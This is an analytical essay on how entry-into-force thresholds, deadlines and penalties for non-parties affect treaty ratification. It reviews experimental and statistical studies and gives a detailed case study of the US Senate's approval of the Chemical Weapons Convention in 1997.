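Barrett and Dannenberg tested their model of trade penalties on 600 students at two German universities. Groups of five played 25 rounds in five blocks. Before each of the last four blocks, they voted on whether to link trade to contributions. If a group chose to link them, trade between contributors and non-contributors stopped automatically. A lone contributor then did very badly. Contributing became the better choice once three of the other four players contributed when trade was valuable, and once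 all four did when it was less valuable.

In some groups a single vote was enough to impose the link, and nobody had to contribute. In others the link took effect only if three players voted for it, or four when trade was less valuable, and those players then had to contribute throughout the block. This second arrangement works much like a treaty that has a counted threshold, set at the tipping point, and a penalty for non-parties. Each treatment had 20 groups.

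| Value of trade | How groups adopted the link | Groups adopting it, first and last vote | Contributions under the link, first and last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | One vote, no commitment | 80%, 80% | 85%, 94% |
| High | Threshold, binding | 50%, 95% | 98%, 99% |
| Low | One vote, no commitment | 100%, 75% | 58%, 72% |
| Low | Threshold, binding | 40%, 75% | 100%, 100% |

Groups were slower to adopt the binding version, but once they did, nearly everyone contributed, including players who had voted against it. The non-binding version was riskier. Of 18 cases in which groups adopted it and failed to coordinate, 15 ended with the group failing again or abandoning the link. When trade was less valuable, groups using the non-binding version never earned significantly more than groups without it.

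Barrett and Dannenberg also tested a version that required the same number of votes but did not commit the players who cast them. It did no better than letting one player decide. Commitment seems to have mattered more than the voting rule, which is encouraging for a treaty that binds its members once the threshold is met.

Under the binding version, a player could not lose by voting for the link, because it took effect only with enough votes to make contributing worthwhile. Yet at least half the groups rejected it at first, and it is not clear why. In a questionnaire after the game, players who had never experienced the link did not expect it to change how others behaved. That belief may have led them to vote against it, or they may have formed it during the game. Legislators who doubt that a penalty will change what other countries do could hesitate in the same way, but unlike the players,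 they could not vote again a few minutes later.

The experiment also did not test whether members would enforce a penalty that hurt them. Players chose the link, but the rules then cut off trade automatically, so players never had to decide whether to impose the penalty after someone failed to contribute. Governments would have to make that decision, often under pressure from their exporters.

### Students and parliaments

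The stakes in these games were small. In McEvoy's 2010 experiment, ten experimental dollars were worth one US dollar. A pivotal player who refused at the threshold of six gave up about 30 cents to stop free riders from earning $1.50 more than members. People might be less willing to act on a grievance if it cost their country billions. But a senator who blocks a treaty does not personally bear the country's loss, so legislators might also be willing to act on resentment of free riders.

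Volunteers may also differ from people who don't take part, a possible source of bias that *Do participation rates vary with participation payments in laboratory experiments* discusses. A more important limitation here is that each player controls one decision and has to make it, whereas a legislature such as the US Senate may never vote on a treaty. These games therefore cannot show whether a threshold or penalty would get a treaty onto the agenda.

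Experiments are more useful for testing the incentives themselves. If players reject a profitable agreement even when they can see the payoffs and face no domestic opposition, drafters should not assume that a legislature will approve a treaty just because its country's ratification would bring the treaty into force. Success in the laboratory is weaker evidence, because real treaties face obstacles that the game leaves out.

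### What negotiators prefer

*Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (Kesternich, 2016) surveyed delegates to the international climate negotiations about participation thresholds for a future treaty. Delegates from small countries with little bargaining power tended to prefer a high minimum number of members. Those from industrialised countries favoured a small group of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition wanted to keep the required share of emissions low, which would let the treaty take effect without their signature.

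The preference of countries in transition suggests that delegates saw it as a burden for a treaty to depend on their country's ratification. A government may face pressure from other states if the treaty cannot enter into force without it, but can otherwise wait. This gives some support to the idea that weighted thresholds put pressure on large states. But the same governments could just have wanted to free ride, and a country that resists a demanding threshold during negotiations may also resist ratifying under it.

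The survey also illustrates the selection problem in ratification statistics, because delegates may choose thresholds based on whether they expect to join. The respondents were negotiators rather than legislators.

### Voters and the president's party

Legislators might act sooner on a treaty if voters cared about it, but voters often know little about treaties. *The Ratification Premium* cites a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia limiting strategic nuclear weapons. A majority of Americans supported it, but 52 per cent had heard only a little about it and 31 per cent had heard nothing. Since so few people were following a major nuclear treaty days before the vote, a date in its final clauses is unlikely to have created much public pressure.

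The president's reputation may matter more than the treaty's details. According to the political science site PoliSciData, the survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* found that hawkish leaders have an advantage at home when they seek better relations with a foreign power, whether or not they succeed. Voters trust their conciliatory moves more, and often see a hawk who pursues diplomacy as a moderate. These experiments were about rapprochement in general, so they do not measure support for ratifying a treaty.

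*The Ratification Premium* applies similar reasoning to the Senate, using a formal model and case histories. In the model, the president and a few specialist legislators know whether the other country can be trusted to comply, but most legislators do not. The uninformed legislators discount a dovish president's assurances because a dove might want to cut weapons anyway. An endorsement from a hawkish specialist is more convincing, even if everyone knows the president won it with concessions on another issue.

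The histories fit this pattern. Republican presidents Richard Nixon and George W. Bush had no trouble winning approval for their arms control treaties. Jimmy Carter came close to trading higher defence spending for support of the second strategic arms treaty with the Soviet Union, SALT II, before a series of crises made the necessary concessions too great. Barack Obama won approval of New START after agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. Four treaties are too few to isolate the effect of party, especially when relations with Moscow changed so much between them, but the cases suggest that a clause making delay more harmful to the country may not win over senators who want something else in return.

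A survey on a frontier AI treaty could test these clauses by randomly varying whether China had ratified and, separately, whether American companies would lose access to chips or markets on a fixed date if the Senate had not acted. Comparing the answers would show whether respondents care more about rivals joining or about the penalty for staying out. Asking people only whether they want an agreement would reveal little about the clauses. Running the same experiment with legislators or their staff would be better still, with an added question about whether they would spend time getting the treaty to a vote.

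## What the ratification records show

Negotiators choose each treaty's entry-into-force clause, so researchers cannot assign clauses at random and have to compare the chosen ones with the dates on which states ratified. Most of this research is about environmental treaties. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of the statistical studies, puts the number of these treaties at more than 3,000.

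The survey cites Leinaweaver (2012), which compared 55 regional and global environmental agreements and found that those with participation thresholds tended to attract more ratifications. That agrees with the game theory, but the comparison is hard to interpret. Almost all environmental treaties require a minimum number of ratifications, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, so the few that don't are probably unusual in other ways too. The comparison also can't show whether requiring forty ratifications is better than requiring twenty, which is closer to the choice drafters face.

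### The threshold as insurance

*Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that minimum participation rules make it easier for states to ratify. Its premise is that a state may want a treaty but hold back because it does not know whether others will cooperate. A minimum participation rule is an example of what economists call a provision-point mechanism. It works like a fundraising campaign that collects pledges only if they reach a target, so a state can ratify early without risking having to carry out the treaty almost alone.

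The insurance gives states a different reason to ratify from the one that mattered most in the ten-state example, where the seventh state joined because the treaty would fail without it. It helps the first state as much as the seventh, and it doesn't depend on any one state's ratification being decisive, which is useful when a treaty needs forty or sixty ratifications.

The two explanations differ on what should happen once a treaty has enough ratifications. If states join because their ratification could bring the treaty into force, ratification should speed up as the count approaches the threshold and slow down afterwards, when the remaining states can free ride. If states were holding back because they were unsure whether enough others would join, there is less reason to expect a slowdown, because they now know that enough have.

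The Montreal Protocol looks more like the second case. It needed at least eleven ratifications to take effect, and 197 parties have since ratified it, according to Koubi, Mohrenberg and Bernauer's *Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. But the protocol also restricted trade with non-parties and helped developing countries pay for compliance, and either measure could have led later parties to ratify.

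### Measuring the speed of ratification

Researchers use hazard models, also called survival or duration models, to test whether the pace of ratification changes. The hazard is the chance that a state that has not yet ratified will do so in a given year. If 100 states could ratify a treaty, and ten do so in the first year and nine in the second, the number of ratifications falls but the hazard stays at 10 per cent, because only 90 states were left at the start of the second year. Half of the states ratify within about fourteen years if the hazard is a steady 5 per cent a year, and within about seven if it is 10 per cent.

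Koubi and colleagues paired 154 countries with 178 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2011. Each row of their dataset covers one country, one treaty and one year, with a zero if the country has not ratified and a one in the year it does. After ratifying, a country drops out of the data for that treaty unless it later withdraws. Keeping it in would make it appear to ratify again every year. Countries that never ratify stay in to the end, because the data still show that they waited at least that long.

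The model then estimates how the chance of ratification varies with features of the treaty and the country, allowing for the time that has passed. Koubi and colleagues found, for example, that countries were more likely to ratify treaties that let non-governmental organisations attend members' meetings.

Even with a hazard model, researchers can easily mistake a change in which states have yet to ratify for an effect of the threshold. Suppose that a treaty open to 100 states takes effect once 40 have ratified it. Half of the states are keen, and each has a 30 per cent chance of ratifying in any year until it does. The other half are reluctant, and each has a 5 per cent chance. The threshold doesn't influence any state's decision. On average, about 40 states ratify in the first three years, so the treaty takes effect around then. The hazard for the whole group falls from 17.5 per cent in the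 first year to about 12 per cent in the fourth, but only because most of the keen states have already joined.

Researchers can reduce this problem by controlling for the measurable characteristics that make states keen to ratify. They can also compare treaties of the same age with different thresholds, such as forty and sixty ratifications. If thresholds matter, the pace of ratification should change at around each treaty's own threshold.

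### Why thresholds and ratifications move together

A more basic difficulty is that negotiators choose the threshold based partly on how many states they expect to ratify. Suppose they expect 80 states to ratify a treaty on an easy subject and 20 to ratify one on a hard subject, and they set each threshold at half the expected number, which gives 40 and 10. If the forecasts are right, the treaty with the higher threshold gets four times as many ratifications, although neither threshold changed any state's decision.

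The theoretical work assumes this. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* models the threshold and the number of members as results of the same bargaining. In Lange and Koeke (2013), negotiators are unsure what their legislatures will accept. As that uncertainty grows, the negotiators first weaken the treaty's commitments, but once it is large enough they return to the level they originally wanted. Depending on the assumptions, they may also change the threshold. A researcher who compares thresholds across treaties is then also comparing how demanding the treaties are.

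Negotiators might also write stricter clauses for harder problems, which would bias the comparison the other way. In *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, an undergraduate paper at Temple University, Diallo (2014) argues that states demand more before a treaty takes effect when free riding is a greater danger. Diallo sorted 74 multilateral treaties by whether they required only a number of ratifications (a low threshold) or ratification by particular states or groups of states (a high threshold).

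Diallo expected human rights treaties to have some of the most demanding clauses, but only one of the 21 in the sample had a high threshold, possibly because these treaties mainly spread standards for how governments treat their own citizens. A state can observe those standards without depending on other states, so drafters have more to gain from a quick start than from waiting for particular countries. The coding is crude, since it groups treaties that need two ratifications with those that need sixty. Still, if drafters reserve named-state and weighted thresholds for difficult subjects, treaties with those clauses will tend to be ratified slowly even where the clause helped.

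It is therefore hard to tell even which way the selection problem distorts the results. To avoid the problem, a researcher would need something that changed the threshold without otherwise affecting states' willingness to ratify, such as a last-minute compromise over an unrelated issue.

### Ratifications that affect one another

States also consider whether others have ratified. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) models a treaty as a game in which governments decide in every period whether to join, while the net benefit of membership grows over time. Each ratification encourages the next if members gain when another state joins, but it gives the remaining states more reason to wait if the gains go to outsiders.

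Wagner uses the ratification dates of the Montreal Protocol, Europe's preferential trade agreements and Germany's bilateral investment treaties to estimate whether other states' ratifications make a state more or less likely to ratify, and by how much. Wagner then changes parts of the model to explore why states' decisions depend on each other, which the dates alone would not reveal. A dozen states that ratify in the same month may be responding to one another, trying to reach the threshold, or acting on the same event, such as a summit. The method separates the influence of other ratifications from other causes only if the model describes governments' choices reasonably well.

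Pressure from large countries also makes ratification records harder to interpret. *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification* argues that when powerful states disagree about a treaty, those that prefer the status quo can be expected to discourage others from ratifying. A treaty could then miss its threshold because one government lobbied against it, and a dataset that recorded only the clause and the dates would make the threshold look too high.

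### Obligations, assistance and rewards

Researchers know more about how a treaty's requirements and benefits affect ratification than about the effect of when it enters into force. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues examined 211 environmental treaties open to every country in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013). They recorded whether each treaty had certain features and counted its ratifications by 2006, allowing for how long it had been open.

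| Feature of the treaty | Difference in expected ratifications |
|---|---|
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Monitoring | No clear effect |
| Enforcement | No clear effect |
| Specific, quantified obligations | −30% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |
| Subject is a global public good | −45% |

The last row fits the theory of free riding, since every state enjoys a global public good whether or not it joins. The result for enforcement is more surprising, because one might expect governments to avoid treaties that can punish them. Bernauer and colleagues cannot rule out that the enforcement provisions in these treaties are too weak to deter governments from joining. Such provisions also mostly concern members who break the rules, so they are a poor guide to the effect of penalties on states that don't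 join. The study did not compare thresholds or starting dates.

Spilker and Koubi studied the choices of 162 countries on 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. They found that "hard" treaties, with precise obligations, strong monitoring or enforcement, and procedures for resolving disputes, deterred ratification. The two studies disagree about the effect of enforcement and dispute procedures, but agree that demanding obligations discourage ratification and that assistance encourages it.

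The figure for developing countries means that a treaty offering them assistance had about seven and a half times as many ratifications as a similar treaty without it. Assistance probably caused some of this difference, since it mattered more among the poorest tenth and the poorest quarter of countries, which have the most to gain from it. But negotiators are more likely to include assistance when they want nearly every country to join, and such treaties would attract many ratifications anyway. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully control for this, because they would have needed a separate outside influence on each of eight design features and doubted that anyone could find even a single good one.

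They do reply to the broader objection that treaties simply reflect what states already want. If negotiators wrote every treaty to suit every state, the number of ratifications would hardly vary, yet in these data it ranges from 1 to 180. The main results also hold when they look separately at rich and poor countries, or at democracies and autocracies. This rules out the most extreme version of the objection, but negotiators could still expect different numbers of ratifications for different treaties and design each one accordingly, which would produce the same variation.

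The features leave much of the difference in ratification numbers unexplained. The study's model predicted 64 ratifications for the Kyoto Protocol, which had 109, and 56 for the main convention on pollution from ships, which had 26. Its prediction for the Montreal Protocol was closer, at 145 ratifications compared with an actual 164.

Nielsen and Simmons (2015), in *Rewards for Ratification*, found almost no sign that states received extra aid, new economic agreements or public praise after ratifying four major human rights treaties. Other governments may have little reason to reward such a ratification, since it mostly affects the ratifying state's own citizens. They could have more reason to do so for a treaty on a shared danger, but drafters who count on informal rewards have little evidence to support them. There is better evidence that assistance written into a treaty encourages ratification,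 though mainly by countries that need money or technology. Such assistance is unlikely to persuade the legislature of a rich country, which would be paying for it.

### Legislatures and elections

Most of these datasets give the date a state ratified but not the domestic steps that came before. The tobacco convention, which had not reached the Senate by 2012, and the Law of the Sea convention, which stalled there, both appear simply as treaties the United States has not ratified. A threshold might affect a president's decision to submit a treaty without affecting the Senate's decision on it, and researchers could not detect this from the statistics.

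Ratification records show that the rules for approval matter. Spilker and Koubi found that countries were less likely to ratify when their constitutions required a supermajority in the legislature. In another study covered by Bellelli and colleagues' survey, Hugh-Jones, Milewicz and Ward (2018) found that countries with more veto players (people or institutions able to block approval) were less likely to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. Both findings fit Putnam's two-level game.

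Diallo cites a 2009 report by Rebecca Johnson for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, which found that public officials debating ratification often look to the entry-into-force clause to judge whether a treaty is worth joining. A demanding threshold could reassure them that the important states will take part, or convince them that the treaty will never enter into force and that ratifying it can wait.

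The timing of ratification also depends on elections. In a master's thesis, *Electoral Cycles and Environmental Cooperation*, Werth (2020) combined ratification dates with election dates and party manifestos for 36 OECD countries between 1975 and 2017. New governments with stronger environmental preferences than their predecessors tended to ratify soon after the election, while re-elected ones tended to ratify later in the term. A fixed treaty deadline will fall at different points in different countries' electoral cycles, so it could be convenient for one government and awkward for another.

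Werth starts from a model by Battaglini and Harstad (2020) in which politicians consider the next election when they choose the penalty for failing to ratify. Suppose that compliance would cost a green party 2, the median voter 3 and a rival party 6. With a penalty of 4, the green party would ratify and its rival would not. The median voter would rather lose 3 than 4, so has a reason to vote green. If the penalty were 6, both parties would ratify and the treaty would no longer help the green party win. A green government negotiating the treaty might therefore prefer the weaker penalty, even though the treaty could then fail if the party lost the election.

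If governments behave like this, penalties have a selection problem too. When a treaty has a weak penalty and a poor ratification record, the penalty may have been too small, or the politicians who signed the treaty may never have been much concerned about what their successors would do.

### Few treaties on security

Only 20 of Diallo's 74 treaties dealt with security, and the large environmental datasets were not meant to cover it. *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* (Karlas, 2023) describes research on ratification in arms control as "very scarce", and most of that research concerns the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

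Karlas has also applied survival analysis to eight arms control treaties open to all states. *Multilateral arms control* covers 205 states between 1963 and 2018, and finds that ratification depends on whether a state possesses the weapons in question and on the external threats it faces. The up to 1,640 state-treaty pairs are plenty for comparing different kinds of state, but there are only eight treaties for comparing entry-into-force clauses, and they differ in many other ways.

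Environmental results may not hold for security treaties. Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, studied how long states took to ratify between 1976 and 2020. States were slower to join treaties that bound them more strictly, but faster to join those with precise terms and those that delegated more authority, such as to an international body. Involvement in a rivalry with another state slowed ratification, while the evidence that alliances sped it up was weak. In the environmental data, by contrast, precise targets were associated with fewer ratifications. A government that worries about a rival cheating may value precise terms because they make violations easier to identify, whereas it mainly learns from a quantified pollution target how much it will have to spend.

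In *Signed but Not Sealed* (2026), Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues found no significant link between a treaty's design and the proportion of signatories that had failed to ratify. They used a database of 128 arms control agreements and tested the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether an agreement was bilateral or multilateral. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly fewer missing ratifications. Some gaps were large, with ratifications missing from 28 per cent of signatories to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 27 per cent of those to the Outer Space Treaty and 25 per cent of those to the Arms Trade Treaty.

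The study concludes that design does very little to predict whether states will follow through, and that domestic politics is probably decisive. Its statistics don't support conclusions that strong. The work came out of a two-day research event, and the design features it reports testing do not include the entry-into-force clause. Its measure also ignores states that never signed and doesn't distinguish a state that ratified within a year from one that took twenty. At least one agreement, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, does not belong in the comparison. It has a gap of 100 per cent, but its negotiators made it a political agreement precisely so that it would not need the US Senate's approval.

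The argument that domestic politics affects ratification rests on earlier research and examples from individual countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point to the two-thirds rule in the US Senate and to bargaining between ministries and the military in China. They add that a longer gap between signature and ratification makes it more likely that a change of government will remove the conditions that made signing possible. They also hesitate to apply the result on verification to AI, because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with looser rules.

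## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the US Senate, 1993–1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The US Senate had the convention for 41 months and approved it five days before it took effect. The domestic steps in its ratification, which ratification statistics leave out, are well documented. The convention is also a useful test because it combined a required number of ratifications, a fixed starting date once enough states had ratified, and penalties for non-parties.

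The most detailed account is *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini 1997), which follows the bargaining almost week by week. All three wanted the treaty to pass and worked at the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation that was helping to coordinate the campaign for ratification. Their chronology agrees with other records, but their judgements about who behaved badly need more caution.

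### The clause and the penalties

Under the entry-into-force clause, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Article XXI Entry into Force*, the convention would take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. A state that ratified after the convention took effect would become a party 30 days after depositing its instrument of ratification.

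The convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, so it could have entered into force as early as January 1995. Ratifications came in too slowly for the two-year minimum to matter, and the starting date instead depended on when the 65th state ratified. The clause did not name the United States or Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, so neither could block the treaty's entry into force by staying out. It also gave no one a way to postpone the start once the 180 days had begun.

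The penalties for non-parties mostly concerned trade. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules according to how useful they are as weapons and how widely industry uses them.

| Chemicals | Examples | Rule from the day the treaty took effect | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with few other uses | Sarin, mustard gas | No exports to non-parties | None |
| Schedule 2: chemicals with some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | Exports to non-parties need an end-use certificate | No trade with non-parties after three years |
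| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Exports to non-parties need an end-use certificate | Members consider further measures after five years |

An end-use certificate is a statement from the importing state that the chemicals will go only to permitted uses and will not be transferred to another country. It must also name the users and quantities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* applies the later ban on Schedule 2 trade with non-parties to both purchases and sales. Acts Online's *Part VIII* requires the same certificate for Schedule 3 chemicals but sets no automatic ban. The American rules in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* give 28 April 2000 as the end of Schedule 2 trade with non-parties.

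The US chemical industry estimated that staying out of the treaty could cost it up to $600 million a year in sales. Very little of that loss could have begun in 1997, because the treaty banned trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members only after three years. Until then, American companies could have kept selling these chemicals to members and would have needed certificates only to buy from them. Some customers might have changed suppliers early because of the ban, but the Senate could have missed the treaty's starting date by two years and still avoided it.

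The immediate losses were in the new Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which was to run the inspections from The Hague. Only members could sit on its Executive Council, and only their citizens could work as inspectors. According to Leklem's *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party*, the members' first conference was to open on 6 May 1997 and appoint the council and the director general. Because of the 30-day rule for latecomers, a state that deposited its instrument on 30 April, one day late, would not have become a party until 30 May, after the conference had opened.

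### Nearly four years without a date

The treaty looked easy to ratify. The Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations had negotiated it, and the United States was already giving up its chemical weapons, so ratifying would mainly oblige other countries to do the same. Tucker recounts in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that Congress ordered the destruction of the main US stockpile in November 1985, and that Bush said in May 1991 that the country would renounce any use of chemical weapons once the convention was in force.

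President Clinton took office a week after the signing. According to MIT Technology Review, his administration spent ten months deciding whether the treaty allowed soldiers to use tear gas in operations such as rescuing downed aircrews. It did not send the treaty to the Senate until 23 November 1993. Democrats controlled the Senate throughout 1994, and its committees held a series of hearings, but no senior official pressed for a vote. John Holum, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had predicted prompt approval and entry into force by 1995.

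Republicans won the Senate in November 1994, and Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who opposed the convention, became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. Helms also wanted to reorganise the State Department. When that plan stalled in the autumn of 1995, he stopped all committee business, including work on treaties. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Ratification Timeline* records a settlement that December, in which the administration agreed to cut foreign policy spending and Helms agreed to act on the convention by the end of April 1996.

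Helms's draft resolution of ratification had more than twenty conditions, some of which would have delayed ratification indefinitely or broken the treaty. Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana, put together a milder substitute, and the committee approved it by 13 votes to 5. In June the Senate agreed to vote by 14 September.

More than fifty former Reagan and Bush officials then signed a letter against the treaty, which former defence secretary Caspar Weinberger presented to senators in person. The White House sent Holum, who was not a cabinet member, to respond. On 11 September Bob Dole, who was running for president against Clinton, wrote to former Senate colleagues warning against "illusory" arms control. The next day the administration, fearing defeat, asked the Senate not to vote.

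The convention already had one deadline in 1996, but it did not lead to ratification. The June agreement got the treaty onto the Senate's calendar, but the country lost nothing by missing the 14 September deadline, because the treaty stayed with the Senate. Opponents had no reason to compromise before that date, and supporters could postpone the vote until a better moment.

### From Hungary's ratification to the vote

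On 31 October 1996 Hungary became the 65th state to ratify, which set the convention's entry into force for 29 April 1997. Even then the White House moved slowly. Parachini (1997), in *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC*, reports that officials drew up a plan for winning the Senate's consent, but that the meeting to consider it was rescheduled four times. They approved the plan in mid-December, when a quarter of the time between Hungary's ratification and entry into force had passed.

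When the new Congress met in January, the treaty went back to Helms's committee, so the approval Lugar had won no longer counted. The new secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, made the treaty one of her two main legislative priorities. Clinton and his new national security adviser, Samuel Berger, asked the majority leader, Trent Lott of Mississippi, to schedule a vote.

Lott responded by demanding that the Senate get a vote on changes to two other arms control agreements, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. At the end of January, Helms listed further matters he wanted settled first, including reform of the United Nations, the State Department reorganisation and a national missile defence. Some of these could have taken years.

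Lott also set up a task force of nine Republicans, not including Lugar, to negotiate with the White House. Most of its members were sceptical of the treaty or opposed to it. The two sides worked through some 30 concerns in about 30 hours of talks. By mid-March the rest of the task force had accepted 17 conditions, but Helms had accepted only eight and was threatening to keep the treaty in committee unless the administration met a list of 21 conditions. Joseph Biden, then the senior Democrat on the committee, opened separate talks with Helms, and by mid-April they had agreed on 23.

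Democrats threatened several times to hold up other legislation until Lott set a date for the vote. They could do this because the Senate schedules most of its business by unanimous consent, which any one senator can withhold. The same practice had helped opponents keep the treaty off the floor. Lott openly scoffed at the seriousness of the 29 April deadline, but reportedly promised the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, that the treaty would come up.

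On 17 April, Lott and Daschle announced that the Senate would vote on the convention on the 24th. The same day, the Senate passed a domestic bill against chemical and biological weapons by 53 votes to 44. Opponents of the convention had written the bill, which gave senators a way to vote against the treaty without appearing to support chemical weapons.

Consent was still far from certain in the final days, when the White House counted eight Republicans firmly in favour and was 14 votes short. Another eleven Republicans were leaning towards the treaty, ten were leaning against it and twelve were undecided. On 23 April the Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) judged that the tide seemed to have turned against ratification. Dole reversed his position that day and endorsed the treaty at the White House, saying that the agreed conditions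 had improved it. Lott waited until the Senate was voting on the 24th to tell senators that the country would be "marginally better off" inside the convention than outside.

The Senate consented that night by 74 votes to 26. Republicans split 29 to 26, and all 45 Democrats voted in favour. Eight more votes against would have defeated the treaty. Clinton deposited the instrument of ratification the next day.

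### What the deadline cost

Krepon and colleagues call the date a "double-edged sword". As it approached, the administration's complaints about delay became more persuasive, but its need for a deal also grew. A deadline helps the side that is less worried about missing it. Helms, who controlled the committee, was content for the treaty to fail, while the White House stood to lose a treaty that the United States had spent years urging on other countries.

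The administration paid in several ways:

- The resolution of ratification carried 28 agreed conditions.
- The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the US Information Agency would lose their independence to the State Department, which would also absorb most of the administrative work of the Agency for International Development.
- The Senate would vote on the changes to the two other arms control treaties, as Lott had asked.
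- Any plan for paying American debts to the United Nations would need the approval of Helms's committee.
- Clinton promised Lott in writing to be prepared to withdraw from the convention if other states abused two of its articles, on technical cooperation and on help against chemical attack, in a way that endangered American security.

Clinton approved the reorganisation on the afternoon of 17 April, the day Lott announced the vote on the treaty. He denied any link between the two when asked whether the timing was a coincidence. Berger was franker about the claim that there had been no trade, telling reporters, "If I were sitting where you were, I wouldn't believe it."

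Helms also won larger concessions in 1997 than he had before. In December 1995, when the convention had no starting date, he had released it in return for spending cuts. In 1996 Clinton vetoed a Helms bill that would have abolished only one of the three agencies, but in 1997 he accepted a plan that went further. The approaching starting date is the most obvious reason why the White House conceded in April what it had refused a year earlier, but it is not the only possible one. By 1997 the administration needed a floor vote and 67 senators as well as Helms's cooperation, and it also wanted Republican goodwill on the federal budget.

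Some of the 28 conditions were harmless, and a few usefully clarified what the treaty required. Others created work for later presidents. According to the Arms Control Association, one required the president to certify every year that the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among governments to control exports of dangerous chemicals, remained effective. A president who could not do so had to consult the Senate about a resolution on staying in the convention. Another condition concerned Article XXII, which forbids reservations to the treaty. Clinton (1997) certified that the United States had told the other parties that the Senate kept its right to make reservations anyway.

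Krepon and colleagues thought the most damaging condition was the one that barred inspectors from taking samples out of the United States for analysis, and they expected China, Russia and Iran to copy it. But they report that it resulted more from a concession the president's own National Security Council staff offered in advance than from Republican insistence. The entry-into-force date can explain why officials were so eager to please, but it did not oblige them to offer this concession.

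### Five conditions that would have kept the country out

The resolution that reached the floor contained 33 conditions, and both sides had agreed to the first 28. The other five were called "killer" conditions because most of them would have stopped the president from depositing the instrument of ratification. The Senate debated each of the five for an hour and then voted on Biden's motion to strike it.

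One condition would have made the United States wait until China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and every state that sponsored terrorism had ratified. Another required the president to certify that Russia had ratified, had given up all work on chemical weapons and was complying with a 1990 agreement with the United States on destroying stockpiles. A third required proof that American intelligence could reliably detect a violation involving as little as one ton of agent, which the administration had already said it could not certify. A fourth would have required the United States to get the two disputed articles rewritten.

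The last of the five conditions would have barred all inspectors who were nationals of certain countries. Leklem notes that it would have invited diplomatic quarrels but was not strictly a killer condition, since any party may refuse individual inspectors. The Senate removed it by 56 votes to 44.

The first two conditions worked like a named-state threshold that applied only to the United States. The convention's own threshold of 65 ratifications, which had already been met, assured each legislature that many other states would take part. Helms and his allies wanted assurance about particular adversaries, which was reasonable because a ban on chemical weapons is worth less if the countries most likely to use them stay outside it. But the conditions would have let those countries decide whether the United States joined. North Korea has never joined, so under that condition the United States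 would still not be a party.

According to Krepon and colleagues, the Senate struck out the condition on Russia by 66 votes to 34 and the one on China and the others by 71 to 29. Republicans held 55 seats, so a united party could have kept all five conditions. Even on the closest of these votes, at least eleven Republicans voted to strike. Lott voted to keep all five and then voted for the treaty. Senators could use these votes to show distrust of the convention without rejecting it.

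### The chemical industry

Putnam expects concentrated interests, such as the chemical industry in this case, to have special influence over ratification. American chemical companies had opposed the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war. This time they helped design and test the inspection system, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association led the lobbying for ratification, although its members would have to file reports and admit inspectors.

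The industry's support was valuable because opponents were presenting the treaty as a burden on business. Helms gave Republican colleagues a huge stack of paper and told them companies would have to fill it all in. Industry representatives took the actual forms, which were short, to the same offices. Opponents also cited the National Federation of Independent Business, which represented more than 600,000 small firms and had raised concerns in 1996. In 1997 the federation said it did not oppose the treaty and did not expect its members to be affected. Parachini thinks few senators could turn the chemical lobbyists away without considering the political consequences.

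The chemical industry had been lobbying for the treaty since well before its entry-into-force date was set. In the summer of 1996, industry representatives met so much hostility that some Republican staff stopped meeting with them, and the treaty failed that September even though its text already contained the same trade penalties. The prospect of lost sales gave the industry a reason to work for ratification but did not by itself produce a vote.

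### Did the date make the Senate act?

The treaty failed in the Senate before its starting date was set and passed afterward, but the presidential election of November 1996 also took place between the two. Parachini argues that several Republicans who voted for the convention in 1997 could hardly have done so the previous September, when approval would have given Clinton a victory while Dole trailed in the polls. The election, rather than the entry-into-force clause, could therefore explain much of the change.

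The Senate did not vote on the treaty in 1994, even though there was no presidential campaign that year, Democrats controlled the Senate, and industry and the military supported ratification. But the president had not made the treaty a priority. The administration did so only after Hungary ratified it, and Krepon and colleagues believe that only an unalterable deadline would have focused the administration's attention.

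Parachini lists about ten reasons for the result, but counting the deadline as just one of them probably understates its effect, because it seems to have contributed to several of the others. The end of the election campaign, Albright's appointment and Biden's promotion to senior Democrat on the committee would have happened anyway. But the White House's campaign for ratification, the concessions and Lott's decision to find floor time all look like responses to the date, at least in part. Dole and Lott then justified their support by pointing to the agreed conditions and to Clinton's letter, which came out of the same bargaining.

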